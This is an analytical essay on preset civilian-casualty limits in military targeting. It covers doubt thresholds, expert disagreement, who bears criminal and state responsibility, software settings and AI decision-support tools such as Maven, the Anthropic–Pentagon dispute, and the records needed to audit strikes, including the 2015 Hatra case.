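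An attacker must first consider any doubt about the target. *Additional Protocol I* requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but states differ on how much doubt triggers this rule. According to Schmitt and Widmar, New Zealand refers to "substantial doubt" and Israel to "significant doubt". Schmitt and Schauss argue that the acceptable risk of a mistake depends on the target's importance. An attacker might accept considerable doubt about someone believed to run the enemy's communications, but less about an ordinary fighter. On that view, Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent was hardest to justify for the junior fighters who made up much of its list.

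Doubt that is small enough to permit an attack still reduces the expected advantage. In this example, a strike would kill the target and eight bystanders:

- If the target is 90 per cent likely to be a fighter, the strike kills an average of 0.9 fighters and 8.1 civilians, or 9 civilians for each fighter.
- If the likelihood is 60 per cent, the averages are 0.6 fighters and 8.4 civilians, or 14 for each fighter.

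Both strikes have an estimate of 8 civilian casualties, so a limit of 10 treats them alike. The limit also does not account for the chance that the target is out. If a target who is 90 per cent likely to be a fighter has a 70 per cent chance of being home, the expected number of civilian casualties per fighter killed rises from about 9 to about 13.

People may also give less weight to bystanders they cannot identify. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch ran five experiments in which 2,204 participants decided whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if the strike would also kill a bystander. Few approved when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many approved when they did not know who the bystander was. Under the legal presumption, however, an unidentified person counts as a civilian. A written estimate that includes every unidentified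 person could correct this bias, provided officers weigh the total when deciding whether to strike.

### Could software weigh military advantage?

Software can already help with the probabilities. It could estimate how likely a target is to be at home, how likely a bomb is to kill that person, or how quickly a group has replaced its leaders in the past. But a person has to supply the value of the effect, because that value depends on the commander's plan. For example, destroying a bridge is worth a great deal if the enemy must cross it tomorrow, but very little if the commander intends to make peace.

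Developers could instead train a model on past approvals to infer what commanders valued, but the model would reproduce their habits. If officers had treated any estimate below 20 civilian deaths as permission to strike, the model would learn to accept deaths up to that limit for almost any fighter, and the result would look like a lesson from experience.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human operator and an AI agent weighing, over a simulated hour, the advantage of disabling an air-defence network without firing weapons against the harm of cutting civilian fibre connections. They could find a lawful balance at first, but it was fragile when uncertainty was high. The score for military advantage fell sharply below zero, partly because the model tied it to authority, while the score for civilian harm stayed high. The planning team's authority doesn't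 change how important an air-defence network is, so the score was not measuring military advantage in the legal sense.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts software as a source of information but says humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* notes that some states already compute casualty estimates, which commanders use as one input to their proportionality assessments. It adds that such tools could help attackers choose less harmful weapons or alert them to nearby civilians, but warns that someone who relies only on the system's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) likewise treats context-specific human assessments as a legal requirement.

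Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that decision-support systems can degrade human judgment by replacing the qualitative assessment the law requires with statistical inference, and that civilian protection may gradually weaken as states accept this. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* raises the related concern that cognitive bias, system errors and speed distort oversight.

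These warnings apply even to a casualty limit written on paper. Software adds speed and can make the number look more like the conclusion of an analysis. A screen that shows "estimate 8, limit 10" in green encourages approval. Showing the estimate's range, the target's expected importance and the available alternatives would at least prompt the officer to consider the legal question.

### How far do experts agree?

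If trained people agreed on how many civilian deaths were excessive, a central command could set that number as the limit. *Unreliable protection*, a 2020 study by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, tested whether they do. It surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or morality of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

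The researchers tested whether experts agreed with one another, responded to facts that should matter, and resisted bias. Experts and officers responded to relevant facts but did not agree on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that, among both academics and officers, Americans and non-Americans differed greatly in how much they agreed with one another. The institute's account gives no range of answers, so it doesn't show whether a typical disagreement was between 5 and 10 deaths or between 5 and 500. A command setting policy could tolerate the first much more easily.

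Wright ran into the same problem when asking three expert panelists at a 2007 training course what "excessive" meant. Wright reports that their answers ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was "unreasonable".

Short scenarios may exaggerate the disagreement because participants have to imagine missing details, such as what the enemy will do next, and may imagine different ones. Blank, Corn and Jensen made a similar criticism of another survey on proportionality. A reply in Just Security conceded that real decisions take such context into account, but argued that someone must still weigh human life against military gain once all the facts are known. Richer scenarios would probably reduce the spread of answers, but there is no reason to expect them to remove it.

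The study also found Israeli officers less tolerant of civilian casualties than American ones. Three years later, the Israeli high command reportedly set its limit of 20. The officers' views may have changed after the attacks of 7 October, or the generals who set the limit may never have shared them. Either way, officers' answers in a peacetime survey are a poor guide to the limit their army will set in a war.

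### What the disagreement means for a central number

Disagreement among experts weakens any claim that a particular limit is correct. A high command that sets the limit at 20 civilian casualties imposes one contested view on every officer, including those who would have stopped at 2. But without a limit, whether a family survives may depend on which officer is on duty. This disagreement therefore supports using a central number to catch unusual judgments, but counts against treating that number as a statement of what the law permits.

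The difference can be large. To kill a junior fighter, ten officers might accept at most 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 40 civilian deaths, respectively. A proposed strike goes to one of them at random, and any superior who reviews it comes from a group with the same spread of opinions.

| Rule | Chance of approval with 8 civilians | Chance of approval with 15 civilians |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40% | 20% |
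| Limit of 10, and officers judge each strike | 40% | 4% |
| Limit of 20, and officers judge each strike | 40% | 20% |
| Limit of 20, treated as permission | 100% | 100% |

In this example, two in ten officers would accept a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. With a limit of 10, a superior must also approve it. If the superior is equally likely to accept, the chance of approval is 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent. If the superior always agrees, as Lloyd Austin reportedly did, the chance is 20 per cent. With a limit of 20, the officer can approve the strike alone, and the chance is still 20 per cent as long as officers use their own judgment, as Wald and Corn claim. If officers treat the limit as permission, the eight in ten who would have refused the strike approve it too.

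Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes from the lack of agreement that armies should concentrate on the process before an attack and on investigating civilian harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article by three of the study's authors on its philosophical implications, goes further. It argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who decides. Good character would help in the case of the lookout and the eight civilians, where no rule sends the decision to anyone else. But a command cannot easily check an officer's character in the middle of a war, though it can require a second officer to review the strike.

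## Who is responsible when a limit is set too high?

Suppose a general sets a limit of 20 expected civilian deaths for strikes on ordinary fighters. An officer approves a night strike on a part-time lookout whose unit has already left the district. The strike is expected to kill 18 people from the families asleep in the building, and it does. The strike is within the limit, but killing the lookout achieves almost nothing, so the civilian harm is clearly excessive.

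The officer is the easiest person to hold criminally responsible, because he or she knew both the estimate and the target's role and could have refused. The people who set the limit, gave advice or built the software knew less about this strike, and a prosecutor would struggle to convict most of them. The state is responsible for what all its forces did.

### An unlawful strike and a war crime

The proportionality rule prohibits "excessive" civilian harm. The *Rome Statute*, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive", so a borderline strike can break the law of war without being a crime under the statute. Michael Wells-Greco analyses the difference between the two standards in a passage reproduced in the legal journal *JUSTICE* (2025). Reasonable commanders might disagree about whether killing a platoon leader justifies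 six civilian deaths, but causing eighteen to kill a lookout who has nothing left to watch is not a borderline case.

A prosecutor must also prove that the accused intentionally launched the attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive harm. Under the statute's general rule, people know of a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk with civilians' lives, is not enough.

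Under the court's official list of the elements of each crime, someone accused of a disproportionate attack must have personally judged that the harm would be excessive. This is unusual, because most crimes that involve a value judgement, such as whether treatment was "inhumane", don't require the accused to have made that judgement. Read literally, the requirement favours an officer who treated the limit as permission and never considered whether the harm would be excessive. But judges may infer knowledge from the facts, and they might not believe that an officer who read "18 civilians" and "lookout" formed no view.

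Earlier case law is stricter. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. It held that a person is guilty of a disproportionate attack if they acted wilfully and knew of circumstances that would lead one to expect excessive casualties. Under that test, an attacker who knew of those circumstances but failed to weigh them would have no defence.

Many cases could not reach the International Criminal Court. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined it, so a strike by either country would normally have to take place on a member's territory. The State of Palestine and Afghanistan are members, but Iraq and Iran are not. The statute also lists this crime only for international armed conflicts, broadly those between states, which excludes a campaign against a group such as Islamic State.

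National military law can punish less serious fault. An American court martial can convict a service member of dereliction of duty for simple negligence. But commands often choose milder measures. After the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, the US military disciplined 16 people and charged none of them with a crime.

### Seven roles in one strike

| Who | What they decided | What they could know | Law that might reach them |
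|---|---|---|---|
| Political leader | To let the general set a limit of 20 | The policy and the overall death toll | Responsibility of superiors |
| General | To set the limit at 20 for ordinary fighters | Reports of earlier strikes | Ordering a crime, command responsibility, military law |
| Legal adviser | To advise that the officer could approve the strike | The estimate and the target's role | Assisting a crime, military and professional discipline |
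| Officer | To approve the strike | The estimate and the target's role | The war crime itself, military law |
| Analyst | To estimate 18 deaths | The building and its residents | Military law, if the estimate was careless or dishonest |
| Engineer | To make 20 the default for every new target | That busy staff might never change it | Assisting a crime, in rare cases |
| Company | To supply the software | How the software worked, perhaps not how anyone used it | Contract and national law |

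The limit permits strikes but does not order them. Nobody ordered an attack on the lookout, so the officer can't plead superior orders, a defence that the *Rome Statute* allows only in narrow circumstances anyway. Relying on software doesn't excuse the officer either. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, notes that the final decision rests with the military commander, and argues that commanders need more technical knowledge and enough time to verify the targets that software recommends.

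The same distinction between permitting and ordering helps the general. Article 25 of the *Rome Statute* covers anyone who "orders, solicits or induces" a crime that occurs or is attempted. A standing permission to risk 20 civilian deaths is not obviously an order to kill 18 people to hit one lookout. A prosecutor would have a better case if the general had also demanded 100 strikes a day or reprimanded officers for turning strikes down.

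Command responsibility covers failures to act. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures. Customary law is narrower and requires that the commander had some information pointing to the crimes.

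The general's legal risk therefore grows with time. On the day the limit takes effect, there are no strikes to know about. After a month of reports in which junior fighters die alongside 15 or 20 civilians, the general should have read them. If the command doesn't count the dead, the general may not know the toll, but a court could treat the lack of counting as part of the failure.

Civilian superiors are held to a less strict test than military commanders. Article 28, as quoted in the database entry *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, holds them responsible only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A president who personally sets casualty limits might count as someone "effectively acting as a military commander", and the stricter military test would then apply. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued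 arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, partly for their alleged responsibility as civilian superiors for attacks directed against civilians in Gaza. That charge concerns deliberate attacks on civilians, which are a different crime from disproportionate attacks.

Article 25 also covers people who assist a crime, but only if they act "for the purpose of" facilitating it, as Ambos explains in *Article 25 Individual criminal responsibility*. The legal adviser who said only "you are within the limit" gave poor advice, but that does not mean the adviser wanted the crime to happen. The analyst correctly estimated 18 deaths, and that estimate should have stopped the strike.

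The engineer could foresee that a default of 20 would often stay at 20, but could not know about the lookout. Devitt (2022), who studies moral responsibility in teams of people and AI, expects society to punish operators after an incident while those who create, deploy and maintain the systems face little accountability. Devitt also points out that engineers' everyday choices affect civilians. If they spend most of their time training software to recognise military targets and little on protected objects, the system will be worse at recognising what it should spare.

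The engineer may also work for the military. According to CSIS, Maven includes a tool that lets users build, test and release functions powered by language models without writing code. If headquarters staff used such a tool to make their own target filter, its default limit would be a military decision, and military law would apply to the person who chose it.

The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so it could prosecute a company's executives but not the company. Civil claims face obstacles too. In 1988 an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and makers of the ship's air-defence system. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of both sets of claims, reasoning that the law did not allow such suits over combat operations.

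### A limit kept after warnings

During the war against Islamic State, media and human rights organisations criticised the NCV as a war crime. In *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, Graham (2018) replies that the mental element of the crime is not met, provided that commanders and targeting staff do not treat the NCV as settling whether a strike is acceptable, or even as creating a presumption that it is.

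Graham is right about the act of setting a limit. A commander can choose a number without knowing that any strike will cause clearly excessive harm, and every strike below it might be lawful. The argument is a much weaker defense for the officer who approved the strike on the lookout, because that officer had the relevant facts. If the officer accepted 18 deaths only because 18 is less than 20, Graham's condition was not met either.

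The case is harder when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the officer's file gave an estimate of three because a phone-based model had missed families who moved into the building. For weeks, other officers had told the general that the model was unreliable, as American officers reportedly told their Israeli counterparts from November 2023. The general kept using the model and did not change the limit.

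Suppose also that the warnings showed that one strike in 20 killed so many more people than expected that the harm was clearly excessive. For any single strike, the risk is 5 per cent, which is nowhere near virtual certainty. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such strike in 100 is

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.994

or more than 99 per cent. The officer took a small risk each time, while the general could be almost certain that some strike would go terribly wrong without knowing which one.

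That probably would not be enough to convict the general under the *Rome Statute*, because the crime requires knowledge about the particular attack. Article 25 covers crimes committed "through another person", even an innocent one, but the general would still need that knowledge. A prosecutor could argue that the whole series of strikes was one attack. Command responsibility would not apply either, because it requires a crime by subordinates, and an officer who believed the estimate of three did not commit one.

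Graham's conclusion therefore largely holds, with the uncomfortable result that a bad estimate can protect everyone who relied on it. The warnings could still support a charge of negligence under military law, and they would matter more if they were more specific. If an analyst had told the general that displaced families were sheltering in this building, the general could no longer claim to know only about averages.

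### The responsibility of the state

A state cannot avoid responsibility by dividing a decision among many people. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, contains much the same rule.

Proving that a state broke the proportionality rule is easier than convicting a person, because the harm only has to be excessive and nobody has to prove that a particular general had a guilty mind. In the case with the estimate of three, the main question would be whether a reasonable commander would still have relied on the model after weeks of warnings. If not, the state may have broken the precautions rule even though no individual committed a war crime.

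Victims may still have no court in which to bring a claim. Foreign courts generally refuse to hear cases about another state's military operations, and the International Court of Justice needs the consent of the states involved. Governments sometimes pay bereaved families without admitting liability, which leaves legal responsibility undecided.

An ally that knowingly helps another state break the law can share responsibility. The reported American warnings about the phone-based model suggest that some American officers knew the estimates were unreliable while the United States was supplying Israel with weapons. But knowing that a model often fails is different from knowing that a particular weapon will be used unlawfully, and lawyers disagree about how specific an ally's knowledge must be.

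### Does a new setting need a new legal review?

Under Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I*, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

A casualty limit looks more like an instruction for using a targeting system than part of the system itself. Military lawyers can check it along with the other rules of engagement. A full weapons review would be too slow for a command that changes its orders within days, as Israel's reportedly did in October 2023. Such a review would also reveal little about proportionality, which depends on the target of each strike.

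The argument for a new review is stronger if the change affects how well the system works. Andersin describes the trade-off in facial recognition, where a lower confidence threshold produces more false matches and a higher one misses more true ones. If reviewers accepted a targeting system when 5 per cent of its identifications were wrong, and a lower identification cut-off raises that to 20 per cent, the system in use is no longer the one they accepted.

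Raising the casualty limit can also make the software's task harder. Under a limit of zero, a tool that estimates casualties only has to identify strikes that endanger nobody. Under a limit of 20, it has to distinguish a strike that endangers 15 people from one that endangers 40, and nobody may have tested whether it can. Ideally, each review would state the range of settings that testers covered. An operational lawyer could then approve changes within that range, while a setting outside it would require new tests and a new review.

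### Does a number hide who decided?

When a strike goes wrong, the officer can point to the limit, and the general can point to the officer's duty to judge each strike. The lawyer can say they only gave advice, and the engineer can say they built what the customer ordered. With a preset limit, responsibility can be spread so widely that nobody feels it, or it can fall entirely on the last person to act. Devitt warns that operators can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a larger system as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

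Devitt argues that people are morally to blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. Someone with bad information is not to blame unless they kept themselves uninformed. An officer who has 20 seconds to decide and a false estimate of three civilians barely meets these conditions. The general who ignored the warnings meets them much more easily, but may not be criminally liable.

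Devitt draws on Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents from deaths that foreseeably result from rules of engagement, weapons choices and tactics. Crawford argues that militaries tend to blame a few individuals for harm that the militaries' own procedures made likely. The deaths in the lookout's building belong in the second group, because a limit of 20 for ordinary fighters makes such deaths foreseeable.

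A numerical limit on civilian casualties usually takes the form of an order that somebody signs, which makes the policy easier to trace as long as the order survives and investigators can see it. Reporters could date the Israeli limit of 20 to the hour because the high command had issued it as an order. If each officer had applied a private standard instead, investigators would have no single decision to examine.

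But the order shows only who accepted up to 20 deaths as a general policy, not who decided that this lookout was worth 18 deaths, and it may have discouraged anyone from asking. A command could require the approving officer to sign a sentence explaining what each strike would gain, which would have been hard to do for this lookout.

### What a supplier can control

Anthropic supplied the language model in Maven. Its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, which did not concern casualty limits, showed how little a supplier can control once its product is in use.

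Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the prohibition as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. A monitoring tool in the government version scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything.

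In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not safe for either use. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and just over an hour later Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk.

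Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have prevented the strike on the lookout, because a human officer approved it. The Pentagon's wording would not have helped either. A clearly excessive strike is not a lawful use, but the company would have had no way to find out about it.

Giving suppliers more control would create other problems. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects to the "operational uncertainty" of letting a vendor reserve control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Anthropic of seeking an "approval role" in operations. He later said Anthropic had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought operational restrictions beyond its usage policies.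 A supplier that did approve individual strikes would know much more about them, and would be harder to excuse when one was unlawful.

Suppliers have more influence before delivery. They can decline a contract, document known errors and choose how the software behaves when nobody has entered a setting. In the example, the company could have left the limit blank until an authorised officer entered one. The general could still have chosen 20, but the number would not have come from an engineer's default.

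The courts have reached different results under two laws. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though it said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's action under the other law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it.

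Meanwhile, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had prepared to replace Claude. According to the district court's order, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before operational use, partly by comparing its answers with human ones. A replacement from another company needs at least as much testing, and a new legal review if it helps choose targets, because Drinkall's simulations suggest that models can differ in the targets they pick.

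## How are the limits recorded and checked?

A command normally writes its casualty limit into a classified order, and the public learns the number years later, if at all. In the United States, official auditors have reviewed the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, but those reviews were not about the limits. The Pentagon has cut that programme heavily since 2025. In 2026, senators proposed rules on military AI that would create some useful records, but none of the rules is aimed at a casualty limit.

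### Where the number is written down

The main record of the limit is the rules of engagement, or an order that amends them. The file on a strike may repeat the limit next to the estimate of civilian casualties. If a command has also entered the limit in its targeting software, it appears in the software's settings too. Palantir advertises a list of the changes made to each target, which is different from a history of changes to a setting that applies to every target.

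The limit in the software can differ from the limit in the order. Suppose a high command lowers the limit from 20 to 10 at 9 a.m. and its staff update the software at 3 p.m. For six hours, the screen would still show that an officer may approve a strike with an estimated 14 civilian casualties. If the officer approved it, an investigator who had only the order would conclude that the officer broke it, while one who had only the software log would see nothing wrong.

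Leaks have revealed some American limits, including the limit of 30 for Iraq in 2003. BuzzFeed News also reports a limit of 6 there after 2010. Testimony can show how people understood a limit, which an order cannot. An intelligence official told BuzzFeed News that when a drone team was discussing the war against Islamic State, one soldier said, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot." This account is second-hand, but it suggests that the soldier treated the limit as permission.

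Lawsuits are a newer source. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, made in June 2026 for a case against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the declaration, the company's chatbot, Grok, contributed to work in Maven that helped American forces use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

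Official reviews can be hard to check without the records behind them. The Cipher Brief describes a partly declassified review of civilian casualties in the war against Islamic State from 2015 to 2017, which concluded that delegating the power to approve strikes was not a major factor in the rise in casualties. To check that, a researcher would need to know which strikes junior commanders approved with that power and what estimates they had.

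### The Hatra file

The best-documented American example is the strike on an Islamic State checkpoint near Hatra, in northern Iraq, on 13 March 2015. CENTCOM's *Executive Summary of Allegations of Civilian Casualties (CIVCAS)* (2015) says the crew knew that two vehicles had parked in the target area and that their drivers had spent about 40 minutes with the people at the checkpoint, while other vehicles stopped briefly and drove on. The aircrew and the operations centre concluded that the two drivers belonged to Islamic State. Four more people got out of the vehicles after the crew released the weapons.

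BuzzFeed News reported that the limit in the file was "NCV = 0". If everyone the crew could see was a fighter, the estimate of civilian casualties was also zero, and an auditor who only compared the estimate with the limit would have found the strike within it.

The military's damage record listed four enemy fighters killed, along with a guard shack and two vehicles. The record might have stayed unchanged if the owner of one of the cars had not written to ask for compensation. Emails released with a later review by the coalition's air operations centre, CAOC (2016), show that the American embassy forwarded the letter, and that an officer wrote that the centre would not look into the deaths until somebody formally reported them. Two weeks later, another officer noticed that the case was missing from the list used to track allegations.

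The investigator counted the four people who had got out of the vehicles as civilians, because American forces presume that unidentified people are civilians unless the facts show otherwise. In 2016 The Washington Post identified two families among the dead and put the toll at 11. The air operations centre checked the video again, decided that it could neither prove nor disprove that number, and saw no benefit in investigating further. The coalition later accepted the figure, according to Airwars' *CI051*.

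| Date | What the military recorded |
|---|---|
| After the strike, 2015 | Four enemy fighters killed |
| November 2015 | Four civilians probably killed |
| June 2016 | Possibly 11 civilians killed |
| April 2017 | 11 civilians killed |

An auditor comparing estimates with recorded deaths would therefore have found an error of four in 2015 and 11 in 2017. Records of deaths, like records of limits, need dates, and their earlier versions need to be kept.

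When Central Command published its findings, Woods (2015) noted that this was only the coalition's second admission of civilian deaths in a campaign that had lasted 468 days and included more than 5,400 strikes in Iraq alone. Central Command completely withheld 74 of the file's 126 pages. Even so, few strikes have such a full public record. The Pentagon later released more than a thousand civilian harm assessments from this war to The New York Times, but most were short, and Airwars counted only "more than a dozen" full investigations among them.

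### What an auditor would need

| Record | What an auditor could check with it |
|---|---|
| The limit in force, and the area and targets it covered | Whether the officer had the power to approve the strike |
| Each change to the limit, with the time, the person and the reason | Whether somebody raised the limit to let one strike through |
| Every version of the civilian estimate, with its method and the age of its data | Whether the estimate was careful, and whether staff adjusted it to fit |
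| Requests to exceed the limit, and warnings that officers overrode | Whether review ever stopped a strike |
| Strikes that planners dropped or changed | Whether the limit prevented any deaths |
| Deaths found afterwards, and how investigators looked for them | Whether the estimates were accurate |

Earlier versions of the estimate matter because a limit gives people a reason to keep estimates at or just below it. Suppose an auditor looks at 1,000 approved and referred strikes under a limit of 10, and finds 60 with an estimate of exactly 10 but only five with an estimate of 11. Planners may have switched to smaller bombs to lower the estimate, as the precautions rule encourages, or analysts may have rounded 11 and 12 down to avoid referring the strike. The first explanation is likely if the weapon changed between two versions of the file, but if only the number changed, the auditor should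 ask why.

Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. A log of overrides would show who dismissed such a warning and what reason they gave.

For Gaza, much of the last row would be blank because, according to Israeli officers, the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed. It could still reconstruct the limits from its orders, but it could not measure how accurate its estimates had been.

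### A strike that the military could not trace

American forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024, after a drone attack killed three Americans in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine-learning software helped find the targets, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024).

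One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), reporters asked Central Command whether AI had contributed. A spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

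The two answers are consistent only if the investigators lacked or did not look for records that would show the use of AI. In that case, "no indication" is little evidence that AI was not used. Airwars had reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

Some of this may have improved since. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. A label on an image helps an investigator only if the strike file shows which images the officer relied on. Likewise, a command could keep a complete history of its casualty limit and still be unable to tell which version applied to a particular strike.

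The al-Rawi family received a letter of condolence signed by the Air Force's chief of staff, dated almost a year after the strike. The letter did not explain what had happened. The family says it received no compensation from the United States.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

The United States had begun to build an organisation that could have kept and compared such records. In August 2022 the Pentagon issued the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and a deadline of the end of 2025. The Pentagon set up a steering committee and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support commanders and collect lessons from past strikes.

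According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the work progressed until early 2025. After February of that year, the acting head of policy at the Pentagon and the Secretary of the Army proposed major changes. Pete Hegseth never announced a decision on their proposals, but the Pentagon stopped some of the funding.

The main official account is a 13 May assessment by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), of whether the department had carried out the plan on time. It found that the department had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives by the end of the 2025 financial year. The Intercept (2026) reports that 133 actions under those objectives were incomplete.

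Staffing figures are less certain:

- Direct Message News' *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (2026) reports a fall to about two dozen, a cut of nearly 90 per cent.
- RT's *Informe* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster, reports that the Center of Excellence alone went from 40 employees to nine in 2025, a cut of 78 per cent.

Both figures may be right, since the centre was only one part of the programme. Neither outlet is a strong source on the Pentagon, but both figures fit the inspector general's account of officials trying to shrink or close parts of the programme.

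For anyone checking casualty limits, the lost records may matter as much as the lost staff. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Such an assistant could help a small team sort through reports of civilian deaths, but it could not replace old strike data that nobody had kept.

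The cuts may also be illegal. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the relevant law, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The request suggests that its lawyers thought the law barred the cuts. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, later told the Army's leader at a hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." In July 2026 ten Democratic lawmakers made a similar accusation in a letter to Hegseth, The Intercept (2026) reported. The legal duties remain in force, but they don't provide the staff to carry them out.

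Just Security also concludes from the inspector general's report that the Pentagon is breaking federal law. The article questions the inspector general's independence, because the administration dismissed the previous one and chose a successor with earlier ties to the administration. But the report criticised the administration's own conduct, so political pressure is more likely to have softened its criticisms than to have produced false ones.

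Congress's audit office, GAO, has also reviewed the action plan, including how the Pentagon used earlier studies of civilian harm. Neither audit was meant to examine who set casualty limits or whether estimates were accurate. On 11 May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced a third review, an evaluation of how US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, selects and attacks targets. If that command uses a casualty limit, the evaluators would have a reason to ask for it.

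The Pentagon still publishes some totals. It acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that excludes attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). But a yearly total can't be used to test a limit, because it doesn't show how many deaths officers expected. They might have expected 150, which would suggest good estimates and a high tolerance for civilian harm, or only ten, which would suggest very bad estimates.

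### What the bills of 2026 would reach

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. None of the provisions that Just Security describes mentions a casualty limit, but several would create records that might include one.

| Bill and sponsors | Most relevant provision | Would it reach a casualty limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons, Reed) | Testing and monitoring of AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Only if the limit is part of the weapon's software |
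| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | A named commander for each engagement or class of engagements | Probably, for the weapons it covers |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans on three uses, including killing without human judgment | No |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Documentation and audits of high-consequence AI | Probably, if the software applies the limit |
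| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Keeping records of targeting decisions | Probably, if the record includes the officer's authority |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly, Cotton) | A study of how AI affects people's skills | No |

Schiff's bill would also require detailed records of how forces selected their targets and would protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Without such protection, an officer who reveals a limit risks prosecution for leaking secrets.

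The provisions most likely to become law are in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that this version would require the systems it covers to "maintain records of target selection data and logic". According to Just Security, the main requirements are in Section 1647, which applies to autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting.

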